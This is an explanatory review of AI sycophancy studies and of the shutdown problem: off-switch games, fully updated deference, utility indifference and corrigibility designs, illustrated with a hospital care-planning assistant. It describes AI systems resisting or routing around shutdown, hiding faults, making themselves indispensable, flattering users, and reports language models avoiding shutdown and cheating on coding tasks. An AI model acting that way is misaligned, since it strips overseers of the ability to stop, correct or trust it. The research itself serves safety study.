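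Comparisons across models show little overall progress. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored Gemini models on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, but the generation between them did much worse.

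Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, and participants rated that version slightly less useful. User demand therefore doesn't always push developers towards more flattery, even though users in OpenAI's A/B tests had liked the GPT-4o update.

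None of these studies tests whether OpenAI's new procedures worked. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with later training. This suggests that developers should look for its cause in the later stages. But Yao and colleagues also found a separate kind of sycophancy with a different origin, so one repair may not fix both. Pulipaka and colleagues write that nobody has established a training method that fixes sycophancy, and cite work in which even carefully filtered training data produced it.

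### How a correction can fail

A system interprets a correction through its behavioural model, which may itself be wrong. Suppose a doctor explains pain relief to the patient, who then switches to comfort care. The original assistant doesn't account for the effect of the explanation, so it gives the new choice the same weight as each earlier one. Its odds on "length of life first" fall from 403 to 1 to about 55 to 1, still a probability of 98%. The patient would have to choose comfort care three times to bring the assistant back to even odds, or ten times if they had already chosen aggressive treatment ten times. Someone has to tell the assistant that the earlier choices rested on a mistake, and the assistant needs a way to use that information.

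A correction can also fix the reported problem and create another. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the eight models a system prompt that told them to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all of them, but they became more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth, and tried it on four models. These are the failure rates for two of them:

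| Model and prompt | Sycophancy | Failing to acknowledge the user properly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, standard | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would choose the accuracy prompt. The combined prompt looks like the better compromise, but the researchers tuned it against their own scoring rules, so its results may not hold in other situations.

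Merker and colleagues saw a similar problem in simulated robots. When only one feature needed attention, telling the simulated person to consider only that feature helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. The robot kept learning about the neglected feature without learning how to balance it against the others.

Retraining a value model on complaints can overcorrect it in one direction because some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose an assistant's errors lead 100 hospital patients to have aggressive treatment they didn't want and another 100 to miss treatment they did want. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second complain, the hospital receives 50 complaints about too much treatment and 10 about too little. Retraining on these complaints would push the assistant towards comfort care, even though its errors were evenly balanced. The hospital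 could correct for this by giving each complaint from the second group five times the weight, but it would need to interview a random sample of patients to find out how often each group complains.

Correcting the model can't reverse an operation that has already taken place. Similarly, OpenAI's rollback changed later conversations but not decisions that people had already made on the old model's advice. The hospital can still reach patients who haven't had their operations yet if its records show which version of the assistant made each recommendation.

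When a system's mistakes change what people want, they can also distort the data used to correct it. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender showed Bob conspiracy theories until he came to like them. Retraining it on Bob's latest ratings would reinforce the mistake. Its developers would need his ratings from before the change, and they would still have to decide which of his preferences should count.

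### Testing whether a repair generalises

After a repair, developers should first rerun the case that exposed the fault. If the system still fails, the repair hasn't worked, but passing shows only that they have fixed that case.

A stronger test uses cases that the developers set aside before starting the repair, where the error has the same cause but the details differ. If the hospital has taught the assistant to check patients' beliefs about pain relief, it should also test the assistant on patients who think that comfort care means leaving home, or that surgery always requires a long hospital stay. An assistant that asks only about pain relief has learned to check for one misunderstanding and will miss the others.

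The hospital also needs cases where the original behaviour was right. Some patients understand comfort care and still want aggressive treatment, and a repaired assistant that talks them out of it has overcorrected. Pulipaka and colleagues include scenarios in which the user presents good new evidence and the model should change its mind. Without such cases, a model could pass a sycophancy test by never agreeing with anyone.

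The number of cases limits what a clean result can prove. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

Thirty tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and the hospital would need about 300 such tests to rule out a rate above 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to cases like those tested.

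Developers should keep the final test out of training. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their automated judge as a reward model, because a language model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules instead of becoming less sycophantic. The same problem would arise if the hospital kept adjusting the assistant until it passed a fixed set of interviews, so the hospital should use new cases after each round of repairs.

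A gradual release can limit the damage from faults that these tests miss. For example, the hospital could first use the repaired assistant for one patient in ten, giving 5 recommendations a day instead of 50. If patients complain immediately, the gradual release may not reduce the number harmed, because the complaint detector still needs about 39 recommendations to detect a rise from 2% to 20%. If patients take six weeks to realise that something is wrong, and 18% of recommendations are wrong, a full release would give bad advice to about 378 patients before the first complaint, compared with about 38 for the gradual release.

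## When an uncertain system defers to people

Containment and repair both assume that people can switch the assistant off. A system that plans towards an objective may have a reason to stop them, because it can do nothing more for the objective once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A goal and some ability to plan are enough to create this incentive, even without a survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that uncertainty about the goal can create the opposite incentive. A system that is unsure what a person wants may expect a better result if it defers, leaving the decision to them. But that expectation comes from the system's value model, so an error in the model can remove it.

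### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a person. It can act immediately, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0. The robot's only aim is the person's benefit, so both receive the same payoff.

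Suppose the person knows U and never makes a mistake. They allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when it is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0:

expected value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and the right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. The robot must make one choice that covers every possible value of U, while the person can choose differently in each case. Deferring is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

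Suppose that, compared with not operating, an operation is worth 10 to a patient who puts length of life first and −20 to one who puts comfort first. The care-planning assistant assigns a 90% probability to the patient being the first kind and 10% to the second. If it books the operation without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it proposes the operation and the patient decides correctly, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Asking is better by 2, the expected loss that the patient prevents by refusing an unwanted operation.

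The argument works only if the person's decision depends on U. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether the action was good or bad, waiting would sometimes lead to the action and sometimes to shutdown, which on average can't be better than the better of the two. The argument also assumes that the robot is already trying to benefit the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a system is a difficult open problem.

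### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the patient decides wrongly with probability ε, whichever outcome they put first. Deferring then yields

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1 × ε × 20 = 9 − 11ε

Acting still yields 7, so the assistant should defer only if ε is below 2/11, or about 18%. The limit depends on the assistant's beliefs. The table keeps the stakes the same and changes only the probability that the assistant gives to "comfort first":

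| Probability of "comfort first" | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the patient errs 5% of the time | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 10% | 7.0 | 8.5 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 2% |
| 0.25% | 9.9 | 9.5 | 0.5% |

The last row uses the assistant's posterior after three choices of aggressive treatment.

Suppose the probability that a patient doesn't want an operation is 10%, but a faulty value model puts it at 1%, and patients err 5% of the time. The assistant then operates without asking, and 100 of 1,000 patients have an operation they don't want. If it had deferred, 5 would have had an unwanted operation and 45 would have missed one they wanted. Deferring is better by about 1.5 units per patient by the patients' own values, but the assistant calculates that it is worse. Overconfidence therefore stops the assistant from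 deferring when people most need it to, because its value model is wrong and they could have corrected it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how steeply the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value. C is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess, so the last term is what the robot would lose on average if they overruled it at random that often. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann formula with a temperature of 1, and μ is 1. If σ is 1, the advantage of deferring is 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125, so the robot acts. If σ is 2, the advantage is 0.562 − 0.352 = 0.210, so the robot defers.

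Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Milli and colleagues make the same point about obeying orders. Making a system as uncertain as possible is also a poor way to secure deference, because the system would then be of little use. In the original model, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from.

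### Which mistakes matter

People may be more likely to make one kind of mistake than another. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow for this and drop the assumptions about bell curves and Boltzmann choices. They model a fallible person as someone who sometimes maximises the reverse of their own values. With two options, this covers every mistake, because a mistake always means picking the worse one. The robot's best choice then depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the person's error rate in each case.

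If patients refuse a good operation with probability ε₁ and accept a bad one with probability ε₂, deferring yields

9 × (1 − ε₁) − 2 × ε₂

If people never accept a bad operation, the assistant does at least as well by deferring to them as by acting, provided their rate of wrongful refusals is no higher than 22%. If they never refuse a good operation, deferring is at least as good as acting, however often they accept a bad one.

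Deferring can therefore be the right choice and still prevent few unwanted operations. Suppose all comfort-first patients share the false belief about pain relief, and so accept the operation 88% of the time, while life-first patients never refuse it. Deferring then yields 7.24, slightly more than the 7 from acting, so the assistant defers. The off switch works perfectly, but because most comfort-first patients don't know they should use it, deferring prevents only 12% of the unwanted operations.

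Even when a system has some doubt, deferring may be better only if people rarely make mistakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that might book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking. For the care-planning assistant, which was also 90% confident, that threshold was 18%. The threshold is lower here because a bad booking loses only 5 on average, while a good one gains 45.

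Neth also separates deferring from learning. If Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time, and the assistant can hear it without giving anything up and then ignore it, listening does no harm. It also makes no difference, because the assistant would book regardless of her answer. The standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation therefore doesn't guarantee deference. The theorem also assumes that the system maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that a system that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer not to learn at all, because evidence can be misleading. Some kinds of caution could therefore weaken the incentive to consult people.

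*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 essay on assistance games, describes a danger of trying to restore the guarantee by making the system assume that people never make mistakes. If a person mistakenly approved a plan with subtle harms, the system would take the approval as proof that the plan was good.

### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider what happens when the machine has private information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant has obtained code that might do it. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and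 running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. A person with version 1.0 expects a payoff of −1 from running it and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person can infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. So even when both sides have the same goal and the person makes no mistakes, the best joint strategy can include bypassing the off switch.

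Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything the assistant knows. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In an example with three operating systems, telling the person exactly which one they have raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant stops asking about one of the two types of code. Letting the assistant send a few messages can also make it defer less, although always deferring is optimal if it can report everything it has observed.

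If people infer nothing from the fact that the assistant asked, extra information can lead them to worse decisions. This may give the assistant an incentive to keep them less informed.

These results come from small games built to show that such effects can occur, not how common they are. The payoffs also assume that the assistant's values are right. A hospital might reasonably accept a lower average payoff from an assistant that always asks, because asking also guards against errors in the value model. The result about full communication gives the hospital a reason to make the assistant report everything it knows about a case before a doctor decides.

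### Learned preferences and incomparable options

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a learning step to the off-switch game. The person tells the robot which options they prefer, and the robot infers their values from these choices before it acts, defers or does nothing. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes errs, a robot that keeps only a single best estimate of their values never defers. Because the robot treats its estimate as exact, it calculates that the person's decision can only introduce mistakes.

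In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, each with 30 noisy preferences, robots that kept a probability distribution, even an approximate one, made decisions close to the best available. This is relevant to RLHF, which usually produces a single scoring function rather than a distribution. But it doesn't follow that a chatbot trained with RLHF will disable its off switch because, as Neth points out, nothing in the design of such systems obviously makes them choose by calculating expected value. The simulations also assumed that the robot's prior was correct, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

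People's choices can also vary because they can't compare the options, which is different from finding them equally good. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between such options will look irrational to a system that assumes a complete ranking, because they may choose differently each time. If a patient can't say whether extra months are worth the pain and answers at random when pressed, the assistant would estimate the patient's error rate at 50%, far above the 18% limit, and would make the decision itself. The concern is realistic, since Boerstler and colleagues found that people sometimes reversed their answers to controversial kidney dilemmas. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people leave options unranked and using a value model that can represent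 this.

Systems that defer to people can also differ in what they propose. Benavoli and colleagues compare a robot that looks for the most valuable proposal with one that looks for the proposal most likely to be approved. If the person judges perfectly and the robot knows their values, the approval-seeking robot may propose any improvement, however small. They call this strategy "corporate" because it leads to many exchanges and some companies charge by use.

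### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

In the original game, the robot makes one decision, so it loses no future opportunities by switching off. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot learns from this that the action is bad. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the other action.

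The essay's solution is to add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off. If the person would use "wait" whenever a better action remained, then an order to shut down means no such action exists, and the robot gains nothing by ignoring it. This works only if people choose the right answer. According to the essay, they are likely to make more mistakes as plans become longer and more complex.

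Breaking a plan into small steps makes each one easier to judge but requires more questions. With a cost of c for each question, the care-planning assistant should defer when

2 − 11ε > c

If patients err 5% of the time, the system should accept a loss of up to 1.45. If its model wrongly gave "comfort first" a 1% probability, it would accept a loss of at most 0.2, even for a patient who never erred. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats how to use limited human attention as a separate problem, and its method doesn't depend on the system being uncertain about people's preferences.

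Corrigibility means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people. The 2022 essay suggests treating it as a matter of degree, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be very safe but nearly useless.

### Fully updated deference

An uncertain system becomes less uncertain as it learns. After ten choices of aggressive treatment, the assistant's odds on "length of life first" are about 485 million to 1. With the stakes used above, it would defer only to a patient whose error rate was below about 4 in a billion. No patient is that reliable, so the assistant would book the operation without asking. If the patient puts comfort first but misunderstands comfort care, the assistant has lost its incentive to defer without correcting its error.

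Once a system has learned everything it expects to learn from people, its uncertainty about their values gives it no further reason to let them decide. Even if some uncertainty remains, a system that can't reduce it will choose the action that does best on average across the values it still considers possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, call this the problem of fully updated deference.

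The incentive to defer can disappear before the assistant has finished learning. Suppose the assistant could disable its off switch, read the patient's old messages, and then decide for itself with an error rate of δ. This would yield 9 − 11δ, which is better than deferring whenever δ is below ε. A system that expects to become a better judge of the patient's values than the patient therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that other sources of information could have this effect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three things that deference depends on: whether such sources are available, whether the system's uncertainty is well calibrated, and whether the human is sufficiently rational.

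*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. People try to switch it off because they don't want the paperclips. The AI asks what their favourite colour is and learns that it is red. It then has no reason left to defer, because it was never uncertain about whether people wanted paperclips.

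### Are the values wrong, or the incentives?

The same essay records an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that the AI in such examples is certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers had given every better hypothesis a probability of zero. He said an AI that started with a broad prior would be cautious, ask permission and keep observing. He argued that even if the prior excluded people's true values but included values only 0.1% different, people could still get 99.9% of the achievable benefit, probably far more than they could get on their own.

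Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. In his view, any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values.

Russell and Yudkowsky largely agree about incentives. Russell accepts that an AI with a fixed, known objective won't want people to switch it off. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, though people still couldn't switch it off if they tried. They mainly disagree about whether learning converges on the right values.

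Some defenders of assistance games conclude that fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. If the system's prior gives the true reward function a non-zero probability and its beliefs are accurate, then a system that resists shutdown is right to do so by people's own values. For them, the real difficulties are choosing a good prior and training powerful systems to keep their beliefs accurate, when competition may reward capability instead. Other researchers accept the argument from fully updated deference as a warning about the long run. They say uncertainty can't replace a learning method that gets the right answer from unlimited data, but it may be useful for a long time before that limit is reached, especially if the science of human decision-making keeps up with AI.

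The care-planning assistant shows that a non-zero prior on the truth isn't enough. It started with a 50% probability on "comfort first", which was correct, but its behavioural model led it to almost rule that out. A broader set of reward functions wouldn't have corrected this.

Russell's 99.9% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it measures error by the benefit people lose, which designers can't observe directly. A value model that looks nearly right can still lead to a large loss. For example, the score that left out the patient's time with family worked well until the assistant optimised it too hard.

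An assistant can keep deferring to people as it learns if further choices can't remove all of its uncertainty. The model that allows for a mistaken patient never assigns more than 82% probability to "length of life first", so an assistant using it would defer to anyone whose error rate was below about 31%, however many times the patient had chosen aggressive treatment. But a patient who is mistaken about comfort care would probably approve the operation, so the assistant should defer to someone who understands comfort care, or explain it to the patient first.

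A vaguer doubt fades faster. If the designer instead gave 5% of the prior to "this patient chooses at random", ten identical choices would reduce that probability to below 0.04%, and the tolerated error rate would fall to about the same figure. The designer could set a minimum level of doubt, but the assistant would then defer because of a fixed rule instead of what it had learned.

Paul Christiano has suggested explicitly training systems to defer. As *The Veto Variable* describes his idea, rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Ryan Carey's work on how the off-switch guarantee can fail, argues for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component is correct rather than an entire prior.

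## Override that does not depend on the value model

An uncertain system has a reason to obey a stop order only if the order can change which action the system expects to be best. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how one programming error can remove that reason.

In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action, which is always worth 1 to a person, and a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. A system without errors infers θ from the person's recommendation and chooses well. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error and the system calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends, even if it learns the true value of θ.

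The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. Each of these results in a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even with the best possible results in the other 95%, the overall average is about −1.05.

Now suppose that the risky action takes the system through a state where the person can order it to shut down, for a result of 0. If the system decides for itself whether to obey, nothing improves, because a system with the sign error still calculates that carrying on is better. If a hard-coded rule makes it obey, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one anyway. The result is 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. The person doesn't need to know about the error in advance, because the system's choice reveals it.

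Carey notes that a wrong prior would do the same damage as a wrong sign. Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period in which a robot obeys every order while it checks how well its model predicts them. This trial might also miss the fault. If the software records "stop" and "carry on" as the same action, it will predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial, and afterwards it will carry on whichever order the person gives.

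### When the system can avoid the switch

The hard-coded rule works only if the system reaches the state where the rule applies. Carey adds a second route to the risky outcome, one that bypasses this state. A system with the sign error takes that route, because a shutdown would deprive it of the 54 it expects. The average result falls below zero again, although the switch still works.

A hospital could have the same problem if its stop button cancelled only the operations that the care-planning assistant booked through the hospital's own scheduling software. If the assistant could also email another clinic, it could get around the button, and a wrong value model could give it a reason to do so.

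The small, verified shutdown module that Carey argues for is therefore only part of the solution. Even if its value model is wrong, the system must also have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Getting these incentives right is much harder than building the module, which is fairly ordinary engineering.

Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't work, because if the reward is large enough to outweigh the task, the system shuts down immediately and does nothing useful. Benavoli and colleagues argue more generally that if being off has a fixed value that is added to the value of the task, no system can be both useful and willing to stop. Its preference for being off has to depend on whether the person has asked it to shut down, and they say this dependence is hard to learn from preference data.

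### Compensation for stopping

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, adjusts the payment to the situation:

compensation = expected reward if no stop order comes − expected reward for stopping

If a system expects 54 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, it receives 54 when it obeys a stop order, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the order. The calculation uses the system's own estimates, so it can work even when those estimates misrepresent what people value.

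In a simple version that Carey tested, the system calculates its compensation once it reaches the state where the button works. If bypassing that state is even slightly worse for the system, it doesn't bypass it, and the person can again get 0.9. If bypassing it is even slightly better, for example because the system can reuse the button's parts, the system avoids the button and the average result is negative. Making the system exactly indifferent between being stopped and avoiding the button leaves its choice undefined. A rule that it should defer whenever it is indifferent would make it defer all the time.

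Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a further problem with utility indifference. Until a shutdown order arrives, the system plans as if it never will, so it has no reason to prepare for one. It might delegate work to other programs that nobody can stop. A later variant, causal indifference, makes the system plan for both possibilities while ignoring any influence it has over which one happens. The system then has a reason to keep the shutdown switch working and to avoid creating programs that don't respond to it.

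Neither method gives the system a reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt's guarantees for both methods therefore assume that an indifferent system leaves people able to recognise when they should stop it. Designers must also specify correctly what counts as a stop order and what counts as having stopped.

### What people need from a switch

Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability as a combination of three conditions:

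| Condition | Definition | How the care-planning assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | If a person orders a shutdown, the system and any programs it has created shut down with probability 1 | It stops, but a booking program it started keeps running |
| Vigilance | The person orders a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect stopping to be better than carrying on | It hides a fault that would have made a doctor stop it |
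| Caution | The expected value to the person of stopping the system is at least zero | It takes over all medication orders, so patients miss doses when it stops |

A system that meets all three conditions provably has an expected value of at least zero for the person. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, the person orders a shutdown and the system obeys, so the result is at least as good as always stopping. The caution condition ensures that always stopping isn't harmful on average.

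A system that isn't cautious could make itself indispensable. Suppose the assistant's faulty recommendations do patients 20 units of harm, but switching it off would do 30 because nobody else could order their medication. A sensible doctor would leave it running, so patients would still be harmed even though the system is obedient and the doctor is well informed.

A system that always judged correctly when to stop could be beneficial even if it ignored orders. Carey and Everitt show that such a system might still leave people without control if their values changed. An obedient system protects vigilant people against this, provided the change in their values doesn't make them less vigilant.

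The definitions of vigilance and caution both use the person's true values. A designer who could write those values down correctly could have the system maximise them, and would have much less need for an off switch. Shutdown instructability is therefore more useful as a standard for judging designs than as a method for producing them. Side-effect penalties and tools for detecting lies inside a network may help systems come closer to meeting that standard.

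Defining shutdown is also difficult. Cutting a system's power may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has passed its work to other systems. Carey and Everitt suggest that a system should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

### Putting obedience above the task

Another approach stops the system from trading obedience for success at its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five scores, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The system maximises their weighted sum. The task score has an upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety failure.

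For example, suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any irreversible effect loses at least 0.1 on the fourth score. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, so acting without approval loses 2 × 34 = 68 points. Waiting also keeps the switch working, so acting without approval can't gain anything on the second score. It can gain at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 points on the other three scores. The system therefore waits, even if its value model assigns probability 1 to the action being excellent. This avoids the problem of fully updated deference, but the system has to ask for approval whenever approval is available.

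The system has to learn the scores, and its estimates will contain errors. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure in a single decision is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

where C falls as the gaps between the weights widen. In the example the gaps are only just wide enough and C is about 11, so a total error of 0.01 points could allow a failure rate of up to 11%. Larger weights can widen the gaps, but they also magnify errors in the scores they multiply.

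The system will wait for approval even if its task score is wrong, but designers still need accurate measures of approval, access to the off switch, truthfulness and side effects. Nayebi says that existing measures of truthfulness and side effects work for short chats, but agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data. The system is no longer guaranteed to wait if an attacker rewrites the scores. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

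### Rewarding a system as if it could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to convert almost any goal into one that accepts correction. The designer first lets the system refuse stop orders without penalty, so it has no reason to avoid them in harder ways. The designer then rewards each action according to the value it would have if the system refused, whether or not the system actually refuses, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

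Suppose a task is worth 10 to a system, disabling the switch first takes time worth 1, and someone would stop an accepting system half the time:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and refuse stop orders | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept stop orders | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch and refuse stop orders | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch and accept stop orders | 9 | 9.1 |

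The system receives the reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, so a later shutdown can't reduce the reward. The best action is therefore to do the task and accept stop orders. This holds even if the original goal is badly wrong.

Override that does not depend on the value model still requires designers to specify correctly which channels carry genuine orders. Interfering with those channels must carry at least some penalty for the system, and the system's original goal must not include preserving that goal for its own sake. A version of the override that also stops the system from creating uncorrectable successors needs a list of the actions that would create them.

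In a simple grid world, the transformed goal usually produced the intended behaviour, while ordinary training and extra rewards for accepting shutdown almost never did. The paper also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. When the prompt gave them the ordinary goal and a way to avoid shutdown, they avoided it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they avoided it 1% of the time. They still cheated about 92% of the time, so the transformation made them easier to stop but did not improve their behaviour on the task.

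### Neutrality about when shutdown happens

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. By "preference", Thornley means only that an agent reliably chooses one option over the other. Someone might choose randomly between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with the chips over mint without. No set of numerical scores can represent those preferences. Thornley's agents would have preferences only between lives of the same length.

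Adding some assumptions about competent choice, Thornley proves that such an agent is neutral, meaning that it never pays a cost to change the probability of being shut down at a particular time. One example uses an agent that wants only paperclips:

| | If it allows shutdown | If it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it stops early | 1 (90% chance) | 0 (10% chance) |
| Paperclips if it stops late | 3 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) |
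| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting scores 1.8 and allowing shutdown scores 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each stopping time. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip at both stopping times, so the neutral agent allows shutdown even though its values are terrible.

The argument requires that resisting shutdown make the result worse for at least one stopping time and better for none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resisting uses resources, but describes exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because the location was convenient. It might also take surviving after resisting as evidence that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting would then give a better result if the agent stopped late, and neutrality alone would not determine whether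 it resists. Thornley's stronger rule, which adds up the results for each stopping time without weighting them by probability, would favour resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only feebly. In the example, this would raise its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that an agent ignoring these probabilities treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown order as a certainty.

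Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train this behaviour. An agent repeats a task without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward for each coin it collects is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, k is the number of possible lengths, i is the number of the current run, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the longer length in its first two runs receives 0.9 times the usual reward for choosing it again and 1.11 times the usual reward for choosing the shorter one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose randomly.

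In new grid worlds, the trained agents scored 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing both lengths equally often and 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21. For the length they chose, they collected coins 11% to 18% more effectively than agents with ordinary training. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar worlds scored 0.96 for neutrality. These are early results on simple tasks. The method doesn't require correct values, but training has to produce neutrality that carries over to new situations, and resisting shutdown must still have a downside for the agent in those situations.

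### How strong is the case for these designs?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these designs can have serious drawbacks. A neutral agent would be indifferent to running longer even if the extra time would let it do far more good. For example, if the hospital had scheduled a restart while the assistant was arranging urgent pain relief, a neutral assistant wouldn't take even a moment to ask for ten more minutes.

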